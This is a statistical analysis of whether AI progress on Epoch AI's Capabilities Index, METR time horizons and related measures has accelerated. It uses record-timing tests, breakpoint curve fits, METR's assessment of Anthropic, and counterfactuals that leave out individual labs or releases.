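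The last row adds five records: o1-preview, o4-mini, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released each on the same day as a stronger model, so the higher statistic reflects joint releases, not faster progress. Without GPT-4's lead, the Laplace statistic is only 0.68 even with these five records.

### Counting models instead of days

Under steady linear improvement, the chance that a new attempt sets a record should not rise over time. Testing this requires measuring the wait between records by the number of models released. Between GPT-4 and the release day of Claude 3 Opus, 54 other models in the data did not break the record. From then on, a new record typically took about ten releases, and the longest wait was 21.

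The Laplace test on these counts gives a statistic of about 1.1 for the whole series (p = 0.13) and about −0.5 without the first wait. Records therefore became somewhat more frequent per model after GPT-4's lead ended, but the change is small enough to be due to chance.

One weakness of this version of the test is that it counts many small or cheap models whose developers weren't trying to take the record. The 54 models that failed to beat GPT-4 include StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, which scored 54. If Epoch AI had included fewer small models from 2023, the first wait, measured in models, would be shorter. Waits measured in time don't depend on how many of the failures the index covers.

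### A regular series since early 2024

Since Claude 3 Opus, the dates of new records have been more regular than expected by chance. Sixteen waits from a Poisson process would have an r of 0.46 or less in only about one series in a thousand. Removing the longest wait makes any series look more regular, but the chance is still at most about 2 per cent after a generous allowance for choosing which of the 17 waits to remove.

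This may be because developers plan their releases and need time to prepare each new model. The series since early 2024 doesn't support the idea that ECI records come in bursts. Part of the regularity comes from merging same-day records. Counting the five extra records separately raises A from −0.40 to −0.13, which is close to the value for an ordinary Poisson process but still not bursty.

Regular waits make it easier to estimate how much the pace has changed. The first eight waits after Claude 3 Opus averaged 58 days and the next eight averaged 46, so records came about 1.3 times as often in the later group. A rough 90 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is 0.9 to 1.9, so the pace may have stayed the same or risen considerably, but it is unlikely to have doubled. By 13 August, Claude Fable 5 had already led for 65 days, longer than any of the later eight waits.

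### What could the tests have detected?

A test on 17 waits can easily miss a real acceleration. Suppose that records arrive as a Poisson process whose rate doubles halfway through the period, so that on average two thirds of them fall in the second half. With 17 records after the first, this raises the expected Laplace statistic from 0 to only 1.19, below the 1.645 needed for significance at the one-sided 0.05 level. Because the statistic varies randomly around its expected value, the test would still detect the doubling about 32 per cent of the time.

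| Change in the record rate halfway through | Chance of detecting it with 17 records (per cent) | Records needed for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 17 | 204 |
| Twice as fast | 32 | 72 |
| Three times as fast | 56 | 31 |
| Five times as fast | 82 | 17 |

At the recent pace of one record every 52 days, the series would take almost eight more years to reach 72 records. The current series is long enough to detect a fivefold increase reliably, but not a doubling.

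Recent changes are even harder to detect. If the rate had doubled only in the last eighth of the period, or about five months, the test would have about an 18 per cent chance of detecting it. This seriously limits its use for finding out whether AI has just started to speed up, because the test mostly reflects the older part of the series.

These figures assume Poisson waits. If records remain as regular as they have been since early 2024, the Lewis–Robinson test should do better, because it adjusts for that regularity. A rough calculation for the 16 waits after Claude 3 Opus gives it about a 60 per cent chance of detecting a doubling halfway through. The test found no acceleration in that period, which is modest evidence against a large acceleration but little evidence against a smaller one.

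### Records since August 2026

At least two more models, and probably three, have taken the record since the September data. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 around 1 September (Latent Space, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely over the next few days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. The exact release date is therefore debatable, and the calculation below assumes 3 September. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

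Whether Claude Opus 5.5 set a record is a close call. Anthropic released it on 22 September (Blake, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58*). A month later, *The Epoch Brief* listed it level with GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, *The Epoch Brief* put the probability that Astra was the more capable of the two at 72 per cent (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Opus 5.5 therefore doesn't count as a record here.

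The next record is much clearer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that it scored 174, five points above Astra. They noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that it was only one data point.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) named it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI, but didn't say which was ahead. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it behind Fable 5.2 on a separate index. The calculation treats Fable 5.2 as the current record-holder and ends on 17 November.

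The three additions bring the series to 21 records and add waits of 84, 2 and 67 days.

| Measure | All waits, to August | All waits, to November | Without the first wait, to August | Without the first wait, to November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected burstiness, A | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Arrival acceleration (area) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Value acceleration (area) | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
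| Laplace statistic | 1.89 | 2.22 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| p-value | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The evidence that records come more often than in 2023 becomes a little stronger, but most of the increase in the Laplace statistic comes from Fable 5.1's two-day lead over Astra. If Astra had come out first, Fable 5.1 would never have held the record, and the statistic would be 1.93, almost the same as in August.

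The new value areas are less reliable than the others because they combine scores from different versions of the index. Between Lee's analysis and late October, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the later switch to Bayesian scoring changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A consistent calculation would still need scores for all 21 record-holders from the same version of the index.

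The remaining uncertainty about the latest records doesn't change the result for the period since Claude 3 Opus. Counting Opus 5.5 as a record would raise the Laplace statistic for that period from 0.66 to 0.99, and counting GPT-6.2 Astra instead would raise it to about 1.03, both well short of 1.645.

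## Are the record scores themselves rising faster?

Most studies of AI progress fit curves to the record values instead of testing the record dates. Curve fitting uses more of the information in each record, but the result depends on the scale, the curves tried and where the series begins. Studies of the ECI agree that scores have risen faster since some point in 2024. It is much less clear whether the pace has increased again since then.

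### A line with one bend

The simplest curve that allows for acceleration consists of two straight lines joined at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time and T is the breakpoint. The score rises by b points a year before T and by b + c points a year after it. For each possible T, a computer finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the records. It then keeps the T with the smallest sum.

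In December 2025 Epoch AI fitted this curve to 17 record-holders from the previous four years, trying 5,000 possible breakpoints.

| | Best estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the breakpoint (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the breakpoint (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

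A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable number. A lower AIC is better, and the AIC was 43.6 for the bent line and 48.8 for the straight one. This difference of 5.2 makes the bent line about 13 times as well supported (e^(5.2/2) ≈ 13.5). However, the ordinary AIC penalizes extra adjustable numbers too little when there are few data points. The usual correction for small samples lowers the factor to about 4, which is modest evidence for a bend.

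The single slope of 8.3 points a year before the bend hides a lot of variation. In the December data, the best score jumped from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, almost as much as it later rose in a whole year. After GPT-4, no model set a record for a year. The scores from 2021 and 2022 are very uncertain, with intervals up to 33 points wide, so the early jump may not be real.

The evidence of acceleration also depends heavily on GPT-4's long lead. Fitting the same bent line to the 18 record-holders in the September 2026 data, which start with GPT-4, puts the breakpoint no later than 29 February 2024, the day Claude 3 Opus took the record. The "slow phase" is therefore just the 352 days that GPT-4 led. Afterwards the best score rose by about 15.8 points a year. This means the curve and the tests on record dates both get most of their evidence of acceleration from GPT-4's lead.

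### How soon could a speed-up be noticed?

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly they could detect an acceleration by fitting a bent line. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, made the models' capabilities suddenly start improving faster, and estimated those capabilities from the benchmark scores alone. They counted an acceleration as detected if the fitted pace after the breakpoint was at least a set multiple of the pace before it.

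With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, whereas the tests on record dates would need several more years of records to detect one reliably. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Detection took about four times as long when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

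The method is fast, but in simulations with no acceleration it falsely detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the period. One likely reason is that the breakpoint isn't fixed in advance, so the method places it wherever chance has bent the series most.

Such a high false alarm rate makes a single alarm weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress has just sped up, and that the method never misses a real acceleration. In 100 such cases, the method would raise 20 true alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would mean only about a 40 per cent chance of a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

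On real data, they found a breakpoint in April 2024 and a pace 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. This agrees with Epoch AI's December result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses use the same scoring method and mostly the same benchmark results.

### Eight curves tested on unseen data

A curve can fit past records well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged curves by their forecasts in its April 2026 study. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how far the curve's predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

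| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change slope once, with the new kind of model |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Can change once, on any date |
| Straight line plus a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
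| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Rises without limit as a fixed date approaches |

Epoch AI applied all eight to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and the WeirdML V2 index. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

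The evidence for acceleration on three measures is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. Epoch AI tested its ranking of the curves by removing observations, one at a time or in blocks, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. Several curves with a continually rising pace performed almost as well as the separate lines. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have known that reasoning models would need a separate line.

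### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI updated the comparison in September 2026. The best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best score among other models had risen by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each group's best score rose roughly in a straight line. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

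GPT-4 strongly affects this comparison too. It scored about 3 points above the line for non-reasoning models, and because it comes first in the series, it makes the line flatter. The other nine non-reasoning record-holders improved by 10.8 points a year. Excluding GPT-4 therefore reduces the ratio of the reasoning models' rate to the non-reasoning rate from 2.2 to 1.3.

One argument for keeping GPT-4 is that starting the series just after an exceptional model leaves out the progress that model represented. Starting earlier also supports the slower pace. In the December data, the best non-reasoning score rose by an average of 6.3 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5. But the interval for GPT-3.5's score is about 18 points wide, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

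Reasoning may not be the only cause of the faster pace. Epoch AI notes that around the same time, developers began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Non-reasoning models also improved quickly after GPT-4's time in the lead, which suggests that some of the speedup began before the first reasoning model came out.

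### One step up or a pace that keeps rising?

"AI progress has accelerated" can mean that the pace rose once and then stayed constant, or that it is still rising. The difference is small at first but grows quickly. A score that rises by a constant 14 points a year gains 42 points in three years, while one whose pace starts at 14 points a year and increases continuously, doubling every year, gains about 141.

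The September 2026 data favour a single step. A straight line fitted to the first six reasoning record-holders, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises 14.1 points a year, and a line fitted to all 13 up to June 2026 rises 14.2. The table compares the first line's forecasts with the scores of later record-holders.

| Record-holder | Forecast from models up to GPT-5 | Actual ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.6 | 150.3 |
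| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.2 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.0 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 165.3 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 165.4 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 167.9 | 174 |

For ten months the forecasts were never more than 2.4 points off. The last two models did much better than forecast, and Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the forecast line. Epoch AI's September trend gave a 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record-holder's score, and Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of it. Three months earlier, in mid-August, the best score had been 2 points below that trend.

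Adding a quadratic term to the line tests whether the pace is still rising. For the 13 record-holders up to June 2026, the best estimate is that the yearly gain grows by 2.6 points each year, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.9 to 8.1. The pace may therefore have been constant, or it may still be rising substantially.

Including the three later models raises the estimate to 5.8 points and makes it statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.006. This result is fragile because their scores come from later versions of the index. Using the original scores for Fable 5.1 and Astra, and taking 3 points off Fable 5.2 to match Astra's revision, raises the p-value to about 0.13. If the higher scores are right, the pace has probably risen again, but there are too few models to tell whether it rose in a second step or is rising continuously.

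### Time horizons

METR's time horizon shows a similar change in 2024. The doubling times below use Epoch AI's list of the 50 per cent time horizons that METR had measured by the end of 2025. The horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 19 minutes for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Period | Average doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2019 to June 2024) | 6.3 |
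| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (June 2024 to November 2025) | 4.3 |

The pace roughly doubled when measured from GPT-4 and rose by a little over 40 per cent when measured from GPT-2. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024. As with the ECI, starting at GPT-4 makes the acceleration look larger because progress was slow in the year after its release.

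Todd considers the time horizon the best single benchmark for watching whether AI is speeding up its own development. Todd notes that many people expect it to eventually grow faster than exponentially. They reason that a model needs general skills in planning and correcting errors to finish a task that takes weeks, and that those skills should carry over to tasks that take months. Each doubling would then be easier than the last. A single change to a faster doubling time isn't enough to confirm this, because under this theory the doubling time keeps shrinking.

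Measurement is becoming a problem. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, a difference of about three and a half doublings, or some 15 months of progress at the recent pace. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

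### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR based its assessment of the company on internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and on interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

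METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 95 per cent interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a good fit can't justify choosing one of them over another.

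METR also considered evidence besides the benchmark scores. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

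The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling of the pace. Brinsa writes that in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. None of the available estimates is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

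METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, it would have been 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run.

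### Why other developers lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors, in which case the lower figure would understate its real progress.

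The public ECI suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap, which is that Anthropic was catching up. An Anthropic model had the highest score in February 2024 and again in November 2026, but in late September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind OpenAI's. Anthropic's best score therefore rose by the same total amount as the frontier, but with less of the rise before late September 2025 and more of it afterwards. The table shows the average rise in the best score, in ECI points a year.

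| Period | Anthropic | Any developer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 to 29 September 2025 | 12.9 | 14.8 |
| 29 September 2025 to 13 August 2026 | 17.9 | 14.3 |
| 29 September 2025 to 9 November 2026 | 24.4 | 21.6 |

Up to November, the pace was 1.9 times its earlier rate for Anthropic and 1.5 times for all developers. These ratios are close to METR's, although the calculation uses only public models and scores on three dates. Up to August, the ratios were only 1.4 for Anthropic and 1.0 for all developers. Most of the acceleration in the public data therefore depends on the models released between September and November, whose scores come from later versions of the index.

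The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and because OpenAI then led the field, the frontier's pace roughly doubled too. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, the frontier's pace did not double twice, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

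The September data fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 16.5 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, so its pace changed little while Anthropic's increased. Google's best public score did not accelerate. It rose by 13.6 points a year from the first Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 to late September 2025, and by 13.0 from then until August 2026. This may understate Google's progress, because its highest-scoring model in August was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its line of smaller, faster models.

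Late adoption can't easily explain why Fable 5.2 scored so far above the old trend for the whole field. A company that is only catching up should slow down when it reaches the leaders. If Anthropic keeps its faster pace while it leads, the case for a second acceleration of the frontier becomes much stronger.

The choice of benchmarks may also contribute to the difference. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, the two indexes could give different rates for the same models without either being wrong.

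### Easily checked tasks

Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may be limited to tasks that suit current training methods. The three measures that accelerated focus mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are ideal for reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Progress on tasks with no clear right answer may not have sped up. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation, since it covers only well-specified tasks.

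Scores on WeirdML didn't accelerate, even though a computer can grade its coding tasks too. Unless its baseline was too short to reveal a real change, automatic grading alone is not enough to make scores accelerate. Developers probably also have to train models for the conditions of the test, so the measured acceleration looks narrower still.

A narrow acceleration could still matter a great deal. Much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, so faster progress on those tasks could speed up the development of better models. The size of the speedup depends on the rest of the work, such as deciding which experiments to run.

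### Gains that can happen only once

Popst suggests in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the acceleration may be temporary because developers are scaling up new training methods from a very low starting point. Suppose a developer spends 1 per cent of its computing power on reinforcement learning. If that amount grows tenfold every year while the total triples, reinforcement learning will use all of the developer's computing power in less than four years, and after that it can grow no faster than the total.

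Popst also points out that ECI scores accelerated at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. AI assistance therefore probably didn't cause the change in 2024, but it could still have caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 and 2026, when coding agents were much better.

METR's finding on training compute doesn't answer Popst's objection, because a developer can use far more compute for reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster. The best evidence that the boost isn't temporary is that it hasn't faded. Reasoning models stayed on the same trend line for 21 months, and the newest ones are above it. According to Brinsa, newer unreleased models also led METR to consider a lasting change at Anthropic more plausible than a one-time jump. Neither fact shows what will happen once compute for reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster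 than total compute.

### Errors that the measures share

Three measures that accelerate together are more convincing than one only if they could have gone wrong separately. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This close agreement is good evidence that both measure something real, but it also means that anything that distorts one probably distorts the other.

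All three measures share a weakness, because developers know what kinds of tasks evaluators use. If developers began training much harder for those tasks in 2024, scores on all three would rise faster even if models' usefulness in other work improved at the same pace as before. Some of the data also overlap, since FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributes to both Epoch AI's mathematics index and the scale that Ho and colleagues built.

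The measures differ in ways that rule out some errors. A flaw in the ECI's formula could change the slope of its trend in 2024, but it wouldn't affect the time horizon, which doesn't use that formula. Stronger confirmation would require testing models from before and after 2024 on tasks that developers had not trained for, given in the same form to every model.

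## What changes when many labs compete and a few releases dominate?

OpenAI set 13 of the 18 ECI records between March 2023 and August 2026, Anthropic set three, and Google DeepMind set two. More than twenty other developers released models in that time without setting a record. A test that treats the 17 waits between those records as independent overstates how much evidence they contain, because most of them depend on one company's plans.

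| Developer | Records | ECI points added after GPT-4 | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 29.3 | 1,020 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4.7 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.3 | 189 |

In eight cases, OpenAI beat its own record. The same happens in sport when one athlete dominates an event. Berdahl and colleagues give the example of Sergey Bubka, who set 19 pole vault records in ten years.

The gains are concentrated too. Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1, released 96 days apart, account for 12.7 of the 36.3 points gained. Adding the three later records, up to November 2026, makes the list a little more even, with 14 records for OpenAI, five for Anthropic and two for Google DeepMind.

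### Leaving out one lab

To see how much the results depend on one company, an analyst can delete that company's models and work out which remaining models would have set records. The table shows the results for Epoch AI's September 2026 data, using the same period, 14 March 2023 to 13 August 2026, in each case.

| Developer left out | Records after the first day | Laplace statistic | p-value | Best score at the end |
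|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1.89 | 0.029 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 162.5 |
| Anthropic | 16 | 1.70 | 0.045 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 15 | 1.67 | 0.047 | 162.5 |

Without OpenAI's models, there would have been more records and almost no sign that they were speeding up. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2-L and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude Instant would each have taken the lead, because GPT-4 would not have already set a higher score. The longest wait for a new record would have been 204 days instead of 352.

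The best score outside OpenAI also rose at a fairly steady pace. It gained about 15 points a year in reaching GPT-4's level by February 2024, and about 16 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. Measuring from Claude 2 instead of PaLM 2-L, whose score is uncertain, lowers the first figure to 11.

The last column shows that the top score still reaches about 162 points by the summer of 2026 whichever lab's models are removed. But the remaining scores still reflect the removed lab's influence on its competitors. Other developers introduced reasoning models after OpenAI had shown that they worked, and might have taken longer without that example.

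### Leaving out one release

The same method works for single releases. If a record-holder had never come out, models that narrowly failed to beat it might have set records instead.

| Release left out | Models that would have set records instead | Records after the first day | Laplace statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4 (both 2023 versions) | PaLM 2-L, Claude 2, Claude Instant, GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 21 | 0.58 |
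| o1-mini and o1-preview | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 1.78 |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 1.91 |

The result depends on only one release, GPT-4, because leaving it out removes the long first wait. Leaving out any other single record-holder gives a Laplace statistic between 1.56 and 2.14.

The two releases with the largest gains hardly affect the record dates. Without o1-preview, o1-mini and o1, the six models in the last two rows would have raised the best score from 130.0 to 141.8 in smaller steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have reached 144.6 points in March 2025. The best score would have reached o1-mini's level 130 days later and o1's level 104 days later.

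Without the large gains of o1-mini and o1, the value-acceleration area since Claude 3 Opus rises from −0.02 to 0.02, which is still practically zero.

### Why a combined series looks random

A list that combines many labs' releases can look random even if no lab releases models at random. Suppose ten labs each release a model exactly every 300 days but started on unrelated dates. For each lab, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between releases, r, is zero. The combined list has a release every 30 days on average, and its r is typically about 0.90, close to the value of 1 for a Poisson process.

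Bursty release schedules disappear from the combined list in the same way. When many labs are active, consecutive releases nearly always come from different labs, so the waits between them reveal little about any one lab's schedule. The Palm–Khintchine theorem states that combining many independent series gives approximately a Poisson process, provided that each contributes only a small share of the events.

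In the table, each regular lab releases a model every 300 days. Each bursty lab releases three models 30 days apart and then none for 540 days.

| Number of labs | r of the combined list, regular labs | r of the combined list, bursty labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two kinds are indistinguishable with a hundred labs but still very different with three. The combined list from three bursty labs is even burstier than a single lab's, because the gaps between different labs' bursts vary in length.

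The theorem therefore applies better to a list of all AI releases than to a list of records. Only three labs set ECI records, and one lab set most of them. Since Claude 3 Opus, the waits between records have had an r of 0.46, well below the 0.71 that three independent, perfectly regular labs would typically produce. This is probably because OpenAI's schedule dominates. From April 2024 to April 2026, the waits between OpenAI models that beat the company's previous best had an r of 0.41.

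Combining labs can also hide an acceleration at one of them. Between 29 February 2024 and 13 August 2026, OpenAI beat its own best score 13 times, Anthropic 11 times and Google nine times. The Laplace statistics are −0.2 for OpenAI, 1.3 for Anthropic, 0.0 for Google and 0.26 for the combined frontier. Anthropic's waits between records were fairly regular, and the Lewis–Robinson test, which takes this into account, gives 2.9 (p = 0.002). Even after a correction for testing three labs, that is strong evidence that Anthropic's records came faster over time.

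### When rivals watch each other

The theorem also assumes that labs choose their release dates independently, but competitors may not. If a lab hurries to answer a rival's launch, releases cluster even though neither lab would have released in bursts on its own. If labs avoid each other's launch dates to get more attention, releases become more evenly spaced.

Either habit is hard to detect from the dates. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day twice in this period, on 5 August 2025 and 5 February 2026. OpenAI had 23 release days and Anthropic 17, spread over about 640 weekdays. If the companies had chosen weekdays independently, at least two matches would still occur about one time in eight.

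A small difference in release dates matters most when scores are close. On 5 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 154.98, 0.09 points short of the record, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex beat that record the same day. If Opus 4.6 had come out a day earlier and scored 0.1 points more, it would have held the record for one day. That extra record would have raised the Laplace statistic for the whole series from 1.89 to 2.12.

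### More releases, smaller steps

A lab can also produce more records just by releasing models more often. Suppose a lab's best model improves by exactly one point a month for four years, and the lab switches from two releases a year to four halfway through.

| | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 4 | 8 |
| Records | 4 | 8 |
| Gain per record (points) | 6 | 3 |
| Gain per year (points) | 12 | 12 |

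The Laplace statistic for these 12 records is 1.5. The Lewis–Robinson statistic is 4.2 (p < 0.0001) because the waits between records are so regular, even though the lab's rate of improvement never increased.

Anthropic released models on four days in the year after Claude 3 Opus and on ten days in the year to 13 August 2026. It beat its own best score three times in the first of those years and six times in the second. Release days increased proportionally more than records did, so Anthropic's records may have come faster entirely because it released models more often.

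One remedy is to measure time by the number of releases. The earlier count included every model in the index, many of them small, so a stricter version counts only launches by the three companies that set records. It counts all the models a company releases on one day as a single launch.

GPT-4 held the record until the tenth launch after its own. Each later record came between one and seven launches after the previous one. When time is counted in launches, the Laplace statistic is 0.3 for the whole series (p = 0.4) and −0.4 without the first wait. The three companies made about 10 launches a year during GPT-4's lead and 25 a year afterwards, which is enough to explain why records were broken more often.

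This clock may remove too much, because labs that improve their models faster have more reason to release them often, so faster progress could explain part of the increase in launches. The data may also be missing some minor releases from 2023. The result still shows that the rise in records per year is not, by itself, evidence of faster technical progress.

### What daily interpolation can correct

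Epoch AI deals with release frequency differently when it fits curves to the scores. It prepares the data in four ways:

- using only the models that set records
- using only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- carrying the best score forward unchanged to each day until a new record
- drawing a straight line from each record to the next and reading off a value for every day

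The third method is still sensitive to release frequency. In the invented example, the published best score lags behind the lab's actual ability by an average of three points when releases are six months apart and 1.5 points when they are three months apart. Switching to more frequent releases therefore narrows the average gap by 1.5 points, which could look like a brief acceleration. With the fourth method, the score correctly rises by one point a month throughout.

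Interpolation also gives each day equal weight, so a busy period with many small records doesn't dominate the fit. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four methods, so release frequency alone probably didn't produce the acceleration it found in 2024.

This method only partly solves the problem. An analyst can't draw the last line until the next record is set, so the method can't measure the current wait. It also assumes that progress was even between records. GPT-4's lead becomes a nearly flat line lasting 352 days, regardless of OpenAI's internal progress. A thousand daily values calculated from 18 records contain no more independent information than the 18 records do.

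### Choosing which models to show

Developers choose which versions of a model to release, and that choice affects the scores as well as the dates. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which use more computing power on each answer, scored 1.8, 2.1 and 3.0 points more than the standard versions that OpenAI released on the same days. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the best Pro score rose by 6.6 points and the best standard score by 5.4, so about a fifth of the Pro rise came from its growing lead over the standard versions.

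Without any of OpenAI's Pro models, there would have been 15 records after GPT-4 instead of 17, and the Laplace statistic would have been 1.65. Claude Fable 5 would also have set its record by a much larger margin, beating the standard GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points rather than GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8.

The selection is more troubling when outsiders can't see it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. An undisclosed policy let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied.

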